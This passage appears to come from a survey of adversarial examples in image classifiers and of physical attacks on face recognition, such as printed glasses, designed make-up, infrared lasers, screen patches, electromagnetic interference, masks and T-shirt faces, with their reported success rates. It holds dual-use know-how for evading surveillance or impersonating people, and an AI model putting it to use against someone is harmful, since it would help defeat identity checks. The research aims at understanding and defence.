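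In this model a single training image is enough to classify 99% of new images correctly. The learner simply uses that image, multiplied by its label, as its weights. Most of what these weights contain is noise. On an ordinary new image the noise largely cancels out, but an attacker matches each change to the sign of a weight, so all of the noise works in the attacker's favour. Averaging $n$ training images shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Over most of the range of budgets that Schmidt and colleagues consider, this makes the classifier robust once

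$$n \ge c\,\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d},$$

where $c$ is a constant. They also proved that no learning method can manage with many fewer examples. Because of the factor $\sqrt{d}$, the gap between ordinary and robust learning widens as images get larger.

Real networks show a similar gap. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it resisted attacks on essentially all of its training images. Much of that resistance didn't carry over to new images, where its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% under attack.

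Classifiers can sometimes be made robust without more data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every pixel takes one of two values. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to become robust, but rounding each pixel before classifying removes the extra requirement. Ordinary photographs have no equally simple fix, but scans of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which helps explain why researchers made progress on digits first.

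### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which even unlimited data doesn't help. Each image has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. It also has $d$ weak features, each of which leans towards the label by a small amount $\eta$, with noise of size 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but if $\eta$ is $3/\sqrt{d}$, the average of all of them gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

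With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ is only 0.03. An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can make all the weak ones lean the other way, while hardly touching the strong one. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of $1-\delta$ then has

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta = 19\,\delta.$$

So a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The strong feature is misleading on 5% of images before the attack. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all images can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, so it must usually follow the weak features when they conflict with the strong one. After the attack, the two conflict on 95% of images, and the weak features are the misleading ones. The classifier is therefore right on at most a fifth of those images, or 19% of the total. A classifier that uses only the strong feature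 scores 95% with or without the attack.

The relevance of this construction to photographs is disputed. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that its altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples, because the attack can turn an input into one that more probably belongs to the other class. A classifier that changes its answer in that case is behaving correctly.

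Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real classes lie close enough together for accuracy and robustness to conflict. In CIFAR-10, turning any training image into one from a different class means changing some colour value by at least 54 steps out of 255, while attacks are usually limited to 8 steps per value. They proved that when classes are this well separated, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is both perfectly accurate and robust.

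Building that classifier would require knowing where every possible cat and dog picture lies, which nobody does. The proof shows that the conflict isn't built into these datasets at the usual budgets, but it doesn't show how to train the classifier. Yang and colleagues blame existing training methods, and tried adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With one variant of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this cut the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images from 43 points to 26. Most of the reduction came from lower robust accuracy on the training images, since robust accuracy on the test images rose only from 48.6% to 52.3%.

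If Tsipras and colleagues' model applies to photographs, larger vision systems and datasets will not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Different training can make a system more robust, but only by making it somewhat less accurate.

### Too few parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate the weakness to the size of the model. Their law concerns the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in a model's output per unit of change in its input. A model with a small one can't react sharply to a small alteration. For a model $f$ with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each,

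$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the symbol ≳ hides logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how closely the model fits the data. In words, a model that memorises its training data has to react sharply to some small changes unless it has very many parameters. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

In outline, the proof starts with random labels. When data are spread evenly through a space of many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere (the "isoperimetry" of the title). Any given function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore matches all $n$ labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions. For one of them to fit, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

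Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on 60,000 handwritten digits. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law's estimate is between 1 and 10 million, assuming that digits really vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions. For ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs, a similar estimate gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had at most about 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons "highly speculative".

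The law also has limits. It gives the number of parameters a smooth fit requires, but a model with that many can still fit the data jaggedly. It applies only to models that fit their training data more closely than the label noise should allow, so a developer can avoid it by stopping training early. It also assumes the data are spread out in a particular way. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and gets a weaker bound, $\sqrt{n/p}$, under which about $n$ parameters might be enough. Bubeck and Sellke measured fit by squared error, which classifiers rarely use, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that Das and colleagues have since extended the law to common classification losses.

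For a model of fixed size, Bubeck and Sellke's bound gets worse as the training set grows. This doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues' call for more data, because they count the examples a learner needs to be robust on new images, whereas the bound concerns how many parameters it needs to fit its training images smoothly. If both results are right, data and models have to grow together.

### Is the weakness unavoidable?

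In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked whether any classifier could avoid this weakness. Their argument uses the fact that, in spaces with many dimensions, nearly everything in a large region lies close to its edge. On a globe with a radius of 1, about 10% of the northern hemisphere is within 0.1 of the equator. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, fewer than one point in three million is more than 0.1 from the equator.

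A classifier has to draw its boundaries somewhere, and no shape avoids the problem. Take a class that covers at most half of an $n$-dimensional sphere. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of being misclassified, with a probability of at least

$$1 - V_c \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Here $V_c$ measures how tightly the images of the class are clustered, and equals 1 if they are spread evenly over the whole sphere. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for the cube of all possible pixel values, where real images lie.

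The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The images of a class are not too crowded together. If $V_c$ is large enough, the formula guarantees nothing.
- The classifier gives every possible image a label, including meaningless noise. A "don't know" answer offers a way out, though an attacker could then push images into that category.
- The attacker's budget suits the theorem. On the cube, the result is much stronger for ℓ2 limits than for the small ℓ∞ limits that most studies use.

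The theorem also covers only whether adversarial examples exist. Finding them could still be too hard in practice.

Photographs probably fail the first assumption. They fill very little of the space of possible images, most of which look like television static. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, 2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the images of at least one class are concentrated in a tiny part of the space. They also proved that one does exist if the classes occupy concentrated regions that are far enough apart. Human vision suggests that photographs meet this second condition. But the proof, like that of Yang and colleagues, doesn't give a method for finding the classifier.

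Shafahi and colleagues found that a larger number of dimensions does not in itself make images harder to classify robustly. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions. They proved that the best possible classifier is no easier to fool on the enlarged digits when the attacker's budget grows in proportion. Ordinary trained networks became much easier to fool, which suggests that the training was at fault. Networks were also far easier to fool on CIFAR-10 photographs than on enlarged digits with about the same number of dimensions, even after adversarial training, probably because photographs vary in more complicated ways. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question of whether this weakness is inevitable is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the budget and how changes are measured.

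But data can't be the only cause. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses related geometry to show that adversarial examples exist even for image networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing from data.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested a geometric explanation on trained networks. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network classified the image as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. Then they measured how many dimensions the resulting "cats" varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, whereas real photographs of one class vary in only about 20. If the images a network classifies as cats fill nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog must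 lie close to one of them.

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had smaller regions, but even the regions of the most robust networks varied in about 250 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained on far more data, including both images and text. Its regions were no smaller, filling more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and the region for a string of gibberish was as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

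The two correlated measures are less independent than they look, because a high dimension may partly measure how easy the network is to fool. The search stops as soon as the network is confident, so if slight changes to the noise are enough, the noise stays almost as varied as it was at the start.

### Scale, training or neither

| Explanation | Larger models | More data | Different training |
|---|---|---|---|
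| Near-linear behaviour | No help alone | No help | Could help |
| Patterns people don't use | No help | No help | Helps |
| Superposition | Unclear | Unclear | Helps |
| Too few pictures | No help alone | Helps | Can reduce the need for data |
| Conflict with accuracy | No help | No help | Helps, but costs accuracy |
| Too few parameters | Necessary, not sufficient | Hurts unless the model grows too | Stopping early may avoid the problem |
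| Unavoidable geometry | No help | No help | No help |

Only two of these accounts treat scale as a main factor, and only Schmidt and colleagues' account suggests that more data could make systems robust without a change of method. In their model, plain averaging becomes robust when given enough images. Under Bubeck and Sellke's law, a model must be large to be robust, but training still has to find the smooth solution that the extra parameters allow.

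The case for different training has better evidence, because when Ilyas and colleagues changed what a network could learn from, its robustness changed too. This doesn't rule out the other causes, since a network could rely on fragile patterns, have too few parameters and lack data all at once. Fixing one problem would then expose the next.

The argument that neither scale nor training can help is the weakest one for small changes to photographs, because it assumes images are more spread out than they seem to be. It does hold when the attacker can make large enough changes. An attacker with no limit can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and a good classifier should then answer "dog".

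## Fooling a camera with glasses, make-up, patches and light

An attacker who walks past a camera can change only what is in front of the lens. The face may be turned away, far off or badly lit, and the colours of anything printed will be slightly wrong. The sensor adds noise, and the software crops and shrinks the picture before it computes an embedding. A physical attack has to work despite all of these effects at once, in a combination the attacker can't know beforehand.

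Faint changes spread over a whole picture rarely survive. In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, altered image files so slightly that people would probably not notice, and the face recogniser they attacked erred every time. The average change to a pixel on the face was 1.7 brightness levels. But when they printed a pattern and scanned it back in, the average error per pixel was 22.9 levels, which would swamp the attack. Physical attackers therefore make strong changes to a small area. People can see the glasses, make-up or sticker that results, so the attacker tries to make it look ordinary. (Presentation attacks, such as masks and printed photographs, work differently.)

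### Designing for many conditions at once

The standard way to survive changing conditions is to simulate them while computing the attack. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this "expectation over transformation". An ordinary attack follows the gradient for one image. Theirs generates many simulated photographs of the same object and follows the average gradient:

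$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda \, d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the object's original colouring and $x'$ the altered one. Each $t$ is a random set of conditions, such as angle, distance and brightness, drawn from a range $T$ that the attacker chooses. $P$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label the attacker wants. The last term penalises visible differences, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

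Suppose one colouring raises the wrong label's score by 10 when the camera faces it directly, but lowers the score by 2 from each of four other angles. A second colouring raises the score by 3 from all five angles. An attacker who considers only the direct view will choose the first, but that colouring raises the score by an average of only 0.4 across the five angles, compared with 3 for the second.

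The attacker has to run backpropagation through the simulated photograph as well as the classifier. This is fairly easy because, once the angle and lighting are fixed, each pixel in a simple rendering is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface, plus a constant. Athalye and colleagues simulated 40 views at each step. They also varied the printed colours and added camera noise, to allow for faults in the printer and the lens.

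They targeted Inception, the classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had attacked with printed sheets. They 3D-printed a turtle coloured so that Inception would classify it as a rifle, and a baseball coloured so that it would be classified as an espresso, then took 100 photographs of each from many angles. Inception classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of its photographs and correctly in 2%. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59% and correctly in 10%. It had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

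Making an attack work under more conditions requires larger changes. On the researchers' measure of visible difference, the average change to their simulated 3D objects was about 100 times the average change to flat pictures. The attacker also has to guess the conditions correctly, since an attack designed for a range of indoor lighting may not work on a sunny street.

A high average success rate may not be enough to evade a surveillance system. The system films a passer-by many times and may need only a few clear frames, so someone who wants to dodge it has to succeed in nearly every frame. An impostor at a door that allows repeated attempts, by contrast, may need to succeed only once.

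Road signs, like the turtle, are convenient targets because they don't bend. Researchers have used stickers to make classifiers misread them. A shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a person detector has to work despite folds in the cloth, but it only has to lower the score for "person", whoever is wearing it. Faces move, and an attacker usually has to leave the face detectable while changing whose it appears to be. *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a gate that opens only when it detects a face that isn't on a blocklist, so someone whose face the detector misses stays outside.

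### Printed glasses

Sharif and colleagues wanted an attack that a person could wear without drawing attention, so they printed coloured patterns and fixed them to the front of ordinary spectacle frames. The frames covered about 6.5% of the cropped face image. The attack was white-box.

They worked before Athalye and colleagues, but handled changing conditions in a similar way. They computed each pattern using 30 to 50 photographs of the wearer instead of one, and shifted and tilted the frames slightly at each step. They also penalised sharp jumps between neighbouring colours, which cameras tend to blur, and colours that their printer couldn't reproduce.

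Three of the researchers wore the glasses to try to fool two networks they had built on a published face recogniser. One network was trained to tell 10 people apart and the other 143, and both groups included the three wearers. The networks were about 97% accurate on ordinary test photographs. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each percentage in the table comes from 30 to 50 photographs.

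| Wearer and network | Dodging | Person to impersonate | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10 people | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| B, 10 people | 97.2% | Wearer C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| C, 10 people (larger frames) | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| A, 143 people | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| B, 143 people | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
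| C, 143 people | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was easy partly because these networks always output a name from their list, so any wrong name counted as a success. Success at impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. Wearer B, a 24-year-old South Asian woman, passed as wearer C, a Middle Eastern man, in most photographs, but as Colin Powell in only about one in six.

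In the last column, the target's name also had to receive a share of at least 0.85 or 0.90, depending on the network. These thresholds rejected about 8% of genuine photographs. Sharif and colleagues suggest that success in one photograph out of six might be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts, but the two weakest impersonations never worked with the threshold.

The training pictures can greatly affect whether the glasses work. With the standard frames, Wearer C failed to dodge the smaller network in every photograph. He was the only person in its training set who wore glasses, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to associate glasses with him. To dodge it, he needed frames covering 10% of the picture. Size also matters for stickers. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier attack whose success rate rose from 10% to 90% when the stickers grew from 0.5% to 2.5% of the pixels.

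The experiment showed that printed glasses can fool a neural network through a real camera. It is much weaker evidence of how often a stranger could do it, because it involved three people, steady indoor light and full knowledge of the target. The researchers did not test whether bystanders would find the glasses odd.

### Make-up

Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, removed two of those limits. The researchers, from Ben-Gurion University and the electronics company NEC, tested people walking down a corridor and designed the attack without using the target model's parameters. They computed the attack on FaceNet and relied on it also working against an openly available ArcFace model.

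Researchers used the gradient to find which parts of a person's face most affected FaceNet's decision. They added make-up to those parts in a photograph, using only everyday colours and techniques, and repeated the process until FaceNet no longer recognised the person. A make-up artist then copied the result onto the person's face.

Ten men and ten women, aged 20 to 28, each walked past two cameras three times, once with no make-up, once with randomly chosen make-up and once with the designed make-up. Of the frames in which the system detected a face, it recognised the person in 47.6% with no make-up, 33.7% with random make-up and 1.2% with the designed make-up. The results for men and women were similar.

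The random make-up was slightly more intense on average, so the amount of make-up can't explain the difference. Random make-up can disguise someone well, but its effect varied too much to be reliable. One man's recognition rate only fell from 66% to 65%, while one woman's fell from 35% to 4%.

The system raised an alarm only after recognising someone in seven frames. If those frames add up over time, it would need to detect a person without make-up in about 15 frames to reach seven, and a person with the designed make-up in about 570. At ten frames a second, 570 frames take nearly a minute in front of one camera, much longer than most people spend in a corridor.

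However, the system was already missing people without make-up in more than half the frames. Many of their scores were probably close to the match threshold, where a small drop is enough to prevent a match. With better pictures, make-up would have to lower the scores further to have the same effect.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested designed face paint under those harder conditions. The team wanted a single pattern that would work on every face and that people could paint on themselves. An optimiser chose the width, angle and colours of the stripes or chevrons, which look a little like CV Dazzle, an older style of bold anti-recognition make-up designed by hand. The team painted 20 people and took 1,120 photographs, in five poses and at two distances, with good cameras and even lighting. They then tested whether ten open recognisers could still match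 photographs of the same person. The table shows results for eight of the ten.

| Recogniser | No paint | Random pattern | Best designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
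| SwinFace | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| EdgeFace | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The best pattern was much less effective on skin than the researchers' simulations had suggested. The recognisers' average accuracy fell to 26% when an image generator added the pattern to photographs, but was 80% on real painted faces. The paint lowered the similarity scores, but often not below the match threshold. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute this to the easy conditions, since the recognisers had clear pictures of only 20 people and the researchers had tuned the thresholds on unpainted photographs of the same people.

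The last three recognisers before the average are transformers, a newer type of network, and all stayed above 90%. Size alone doesn't explain which recognisers resisted. The three IResNets share a design and a training set, but the smallest did best and the middle-sized one did worst.

These results are consistent with the make-up study. Guetta and colleagues tailored the make-up to each person and tested it on one recogniser, in footage where recognition was already failing half the time. Fooling ten recognisers with a general pattern in excellent pictures is much harder. Whether the 1.2% or the 80% figure is relevant depends on which of these situations applies.

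### Infrared light

People see light with wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres. The sensors in ordinary digital cameras respond up to about 1,000, so they can record infrared light that nobody nearby notices.

Wang and colleagues built a small infrared laser into a pair of glasses and pointed it at the camera. The light appears in the picture as a bright spot with rings and a haze over the face, and this changes the embedding. If the light is too weak, the system still recognises the wearer, and if it is too strong, the system finds no face. In a trial of five people against FaceNet, an average of only 18 of 190 brightness settings prevented recognition while still letting the system detect a face. The settings that worked differed from person to person.

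Impersonation was harder still. Fifteen wearers tried every setting against five randomly chosen targets, and the success rate was at most 0.77% for any target and zero for two of them. The researchers then simulated the laser's effect first and chose the wearers and settings most likely to succeed. They report that this attack can succeed about 80% of the time within eight seconds. The attacker must stand 20 to 60 centimetres from the camera and aim at the lens, which is much more practical at a door terminal than with a street camera.

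Glasses that block infrared work differently. Some recognition systems work in the dark by shining infrared lamps on the face and photographing the reflection. Lenses that absorb or reflect infrared can hide the eyes from these systems. They have little effect on visible-light cameras, which use the same light that people see by. The lenses must let that light through for the wearer to see, so the camera gets roughly the same picture as it would with ordinary clear glasses. Many visible-light cameras also filter out most infrared before it reaches the sensor, so they record little of it anyway. Very dark lenses would hide the eyes from these cameras too, but by blocking visible light.

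Ordinary glasses do little to hinder modern recognisers. In the face-paint experiment, accuracy was 1.9 percentage points higher on average when participants wore their own glasses. Adding infrared light doesn't reliably hide a face either. Wang and colleagues ran two modern face detectors on published pictures of people wearing an older visor fitted with infrared lamps, and both detectors found the faces.

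Printed glasses can fool systems that do use infrared, if the attacker designs the pattern for infrared. Cohen and Sharif (2023), in *Accessorize in the Dark*, photographed a printed range of greys with an infrared camera to learn how each appeared in infrared, and used those greys in the frames. Three people wore the glasses in a dark room and were tested against six open recognition models. On average, they dodged recognition in 98% of photographs and impersonated a randomly chosen person in 78%. Additional training to resist such attacks lowered the impersonation rate for one of the models to 37%, but wearers still dodged recognition 97% of the time.

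Those figures are for an attacker who has the model being fooled. When Cohen and Sharif tried the dodging glasses on related models, the glasses worked in 23% to 63% of photographs. When they tried them on models with a different architecture, the glasses worked in at most 13%, except for one pair of models where they worked in 33%. The models also had no match threshold and always picked the most similar person in the gallery, which makes it easier to pass as someone else.

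### Tests on products

All these physical results come from open models, which researchers can download and run. This is typical of the field. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers published since 2016. It cites 26 for experiments in laboratory set-ups and only four for tests on complete systems, such as phones and payment apps.

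Researchers can test a commercial service in a laboratory experiment by photographing a person in glasses and uploading the picture. This tests the company's recogniser but bypasses the product's own camera and any check that the face is live. Sharif and colleagues didn't use physical glasses when they tested Face++, but added them digitally to the image files. All four impersonations they tried worked, after an average of 25 to 134 queries.

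In the face-paint study, several participants reported that they couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID while painted, but nobody counted the attempts. Phone makers probably set strict thresholds, which make dodging easier and impersonation harder. The reports therefore don't show whether paint could help a stranger unlock a participant's phone.

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial recognition camera, whose make they don't name, without access to its software. Their patch was an image on a phone screen that the user held near their mouth. A screen reproduces colours and fine detail better than a printer, and the user can switch patterns in seconds. The team computed the patches on three open recognisers together, to make them more likely to work on the camera too.

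Five volunteers tried five patches each, five times per patch. The better version of the method stopped the camera from identifying the person correctly in 56% of the 125 trials, and the other version in 48%. Three earlier attacks, shown on the phone in the same way, succeeded in 24% to 28%. The researchers say the camera still handled a person correctly when the screen was blank or showed a random pattern, but they give no success rates for these controls, so it is hard to say how much of the 56% came from covering part of the face. The pattern must account for some of it, since the earlier patches were only about half as effective.

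An attacker can also interfere with the camera's electronics rather than alter the face. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, held a loop of wire carrying a rapidly changing current within a few centimetres of an unmodified Samsung phone. The loop's field disturbed the timing of the phone's sensor readout, leaving faint vertical lines that drifted across the picture. These lines were not computed to mislead a particular network.

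The researchers showed the phone 50 faces on a laptop screen, with and without interference, and ran the video through seven face matchers. At a threshold meant to allow one false match in 1,000, the commercial product VeriLook missed no true matches without interference and 22% with it. It missed every match for 11 of the 50 people and none for the other 39. DINOv3, a general-purpose image model from Meta, went from missing under 1% of matches to missing all of them. Three other open models got worse by only about two percentage points, and two ArcFace models made no errors with or without interference.

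Fitzsimmons and Czajka recommend ArcFace's training method as the best defence, but the evidence for this is weak. A third model trained with the same method got slightly worse, and the two that resisted were far larger, so their size or training data may have protected them.

The measurements also have problems. The researchers set each threshold using 1,225 pairs of different people, so the threshold for a false match rate of one in 1,000 depends on about one pair. And they compared frames from the same video with each other, whereas a phone would compare the disturbed picture with a clean one stored earlier. The miss rates could then be quite different.

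## Masks, printed faces, blended passport photographs and injected video

Designed glasses, make-up and light work by changing how a network responds to a face. An attacker with a good photograph of Ana may not need them. If the attacker holds the photograph up to a phone, the recogniser turns it into an embedding close to Ana's stored one and reports a match. The picture does show Ana's face, so the matching software has worked as designed, but it cannot detect whether she is present.

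An adversarial example makes a network give a wrong answer, while a false face makes it give a reasonable answer about a deceptive picture. That picture may come from a copy shown to the camera (a presentation attack), a stored photograph that blends two people (a morph) or false video that replaces the camera's feed (an injection attack). The boundary with adversarial examples isn't sharp. Kilany and Mahfouz, for example, group eyeglasses with masks and replayed videos.

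### Why a better matcher can accept a copy more readily

Developers improve a matcher by training it to ignore differences between pictures of the same person, such as light, lens and blur. Printing a photograph and filming the print changes a picture in much the same ways. In an invented example, an older matcher with a threshold of 0.40 gives Ana 0.38 in poor light and a good print of her 0.35, so it rejects both. A better matcher might give them 0.55 and 0.52, and so accept both.

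There is some evidence that more accurate face recognisers are more prone to attacks using printed photographs and replayed videos. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) infer this in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* from earlier tests in which most recognisers accepted more than 90% of such copies. One algorithm accepted fewer but also rejected many genuine users, so it resisted copies partly because it was bad at recognising anyone. The inference depends heavily on that one weak algorithm, and the tests set their thresholds in different ways.

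Accuracy can also make a matcher harder to fool, because the operator can set a threshold strict enough to stop some imperfect copies without locking out many genuine users. Ibsen and colleagues cite a test of two commercial systems against custom silicone masks of eight people. The systems accepted up to 28% of the masks at thresholds that let through one stranger in 1,000, but kept the masks out at one in 10,000. A sharp photograph is harder to stop this way because it preserves nearly everything the matcher uses.

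### Checking that the face is live

Because the matcher can't distinguish a person from a good copy, developers add a separate check, known as presentation attack detection or liveness detection. Some checks look for traces of the copying process, such as the ripple pattern that appears when a camera films a screen, or skin that has lost its fine texture. Others look for signs of life, such as the slight change in skin colour with each heartbeat, which software can detect in video. A system can also ask the user to blink or turn their head.

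A depth check measures the shape of whatever is in front of the camera. Apple's Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face and builds a depth map from them, and a photograph produces a flat map. A mask is three-dimensional, so a system also needs another cue to detect one. Fortune (2019) reported that the AI company Kneron had used high-quality 3D masks to buy goods through face-payment terminals in Asian shops.

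A printed photograph of the owner still unlocks many phones. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* reports that Which?, a British consumer organisation, has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and unlocked 133 of them this way. The failure rate was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports similar results from a consumers' association, which found that a photograph unlocked 69% of the phones it had tested since June 2023 that were still on sale, compared with 43% in its tests three years earlier. These figures show that better face matching hasn't eliminated the attack, but they don't prove that any manufacturer's software got worse, because the mix of phones changes from year to year.

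Manufacturers know how to stop photographs from unlocking phones, so the weakness in phones that still allow it is largely a product decision. Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones passed the Which? test that the S25 range had failed. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 use an ordinary camera and better software to resist photographs, without a depth sensor. Several companies told Which? that they offer the weaker kind of face unlock for convenience and not for payments, and most British banking apps do not rely on it.

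### Two ways for a liveness check to fail

A check that rejected everybody would stop every mask. Testers therefore report two error rates, which the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines:

$$\text{APCER} = \frac{\text{fakes classified as genuine}}{\text{fakes presented}}, \qquad \text{BPCER} = \frac{\text{genuine faces classified as fakes}}{\text{genuine faces presented}}$$

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate. Making the check stricter lowers APCER and raises BPCER. Researchers often quote the equal error rate, the value at the setting where the two are the same. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) also covers the matcher. It is the share of fakes that the system accepts as the person being imitated.

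Some products have rejected every fake in laboratory tests. Biometric Update's *HyperVerge passes BixeLab IAD and Level 3 PAD evaluations* describes an independent test of an Indian company's identity check. The laboratory presented 150 physical fakes, including custom silicone masks and sculpted replicas, and the product rejected them all. It also wrongly rejected 4% of genuine attempts, although every genuine user got through within a few tries. According to Biometric Update's *Dermalog catches every spoof in Fime PAD tests for face, fingerprint biometrics*, another laboratory made 1,500 attempts to fool a German company's face software and fingerprint scanner. None succeeded, and the face software rejected no genuine users.

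However, a perfect score on 150 fakes doesn't mean that the true success rate of such fakes is zero. If 2% of them could get through, a laboratory would still see all 150 fail about 5% of the time. The result also applies only to the kinds of fake that the laboratory made.

### A face on a shirt

Border authorities have identified T-shirts with printed faces as a possible means of attack. The shirts are cheap, and an attacker can hide one under a jacket until the last moment. For *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022), Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues printed 100 shirts with computer-generated faces. Eight people modelled them in eight poses, with at least two people wearing each shirt, which produced 1,608 images.

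The attack works only if the system finds the face on the shirt. Three open face detectors found it more than 99% of the time on average. They usually found the wearer's real face as well, even when the wearer had a face mask on (97%). Covering the face with the hands reduced this to 8%. Two recognisers then accepted about 99% of the printed faces as the person depicted. That figure applies when the attacker has the same photograph the system uses for comparison, perhaps from a stolen identity document.

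Existing liveness checks did only moderately well. The best of five methods, which combined several others, had an equal error rate of about 12.5%. These methods analyze only the face. In their 2026 study, Ibsen and colleagues used the whole picture instead. Their software draws one box around the person and another around the face, then measures how far the top of the face lies below the top of the person. This distance is much larger for a face on someone's chest than for a real face.

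This rule separated all 1,608 attack images from the 152 genuine ones. But Ibsen and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same images, so they haven't shown how well the rule works on new ones. The rule also assumes that only one person is in view, and it could fail if the attacker held the shirt up in front of their own face. They suggest combining it with ordinary liveness checks, which could deal with that case. Their result shows that an attack can be easy to stop once a defender knows what it looks like.

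### Nylon masks

Defenders often don't know what the next fake will look like. In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, including researchers from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, tested a new kind of mask, a stretchy nylon hood with someone's photograph printed on it. They ordered 28 of these from a seller on Etsy. Twenty-five people wore the masks on the face and on the back of the head, and the researchers also put them on mannequins. They used an iPhone to collect 51,218 attack images and 3,760 genuine images of 100 people.

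The researchers ran five published liveness detectors on these images. They used four versions of each, trained on different combinations of older datasets that contained other kinds of fake but no nylon masks. The table shows the average equal error rates.

| Detector | Mask on a person's face | Mask on the back of the head | Mask on a mannequin's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
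| DGUA | 3.4% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| FLIP | 9.1% | 5.9% | 15.7% |
| LMFD | 12.6% | 9.2% | 12.5% |
| GACD | 17.4% | 28.4% | 20.0% |

The best detectors performed well on a material they had not been trained on. Manasa and colleagues suggest that stretching the print over a face blurs it evenly, which gives detectors a consistent feature to find. GACD's performance depended heavily on its training data. For masks on a person's face, the standard deviation in error between its four versions was 21 percentage points, more than its average error.

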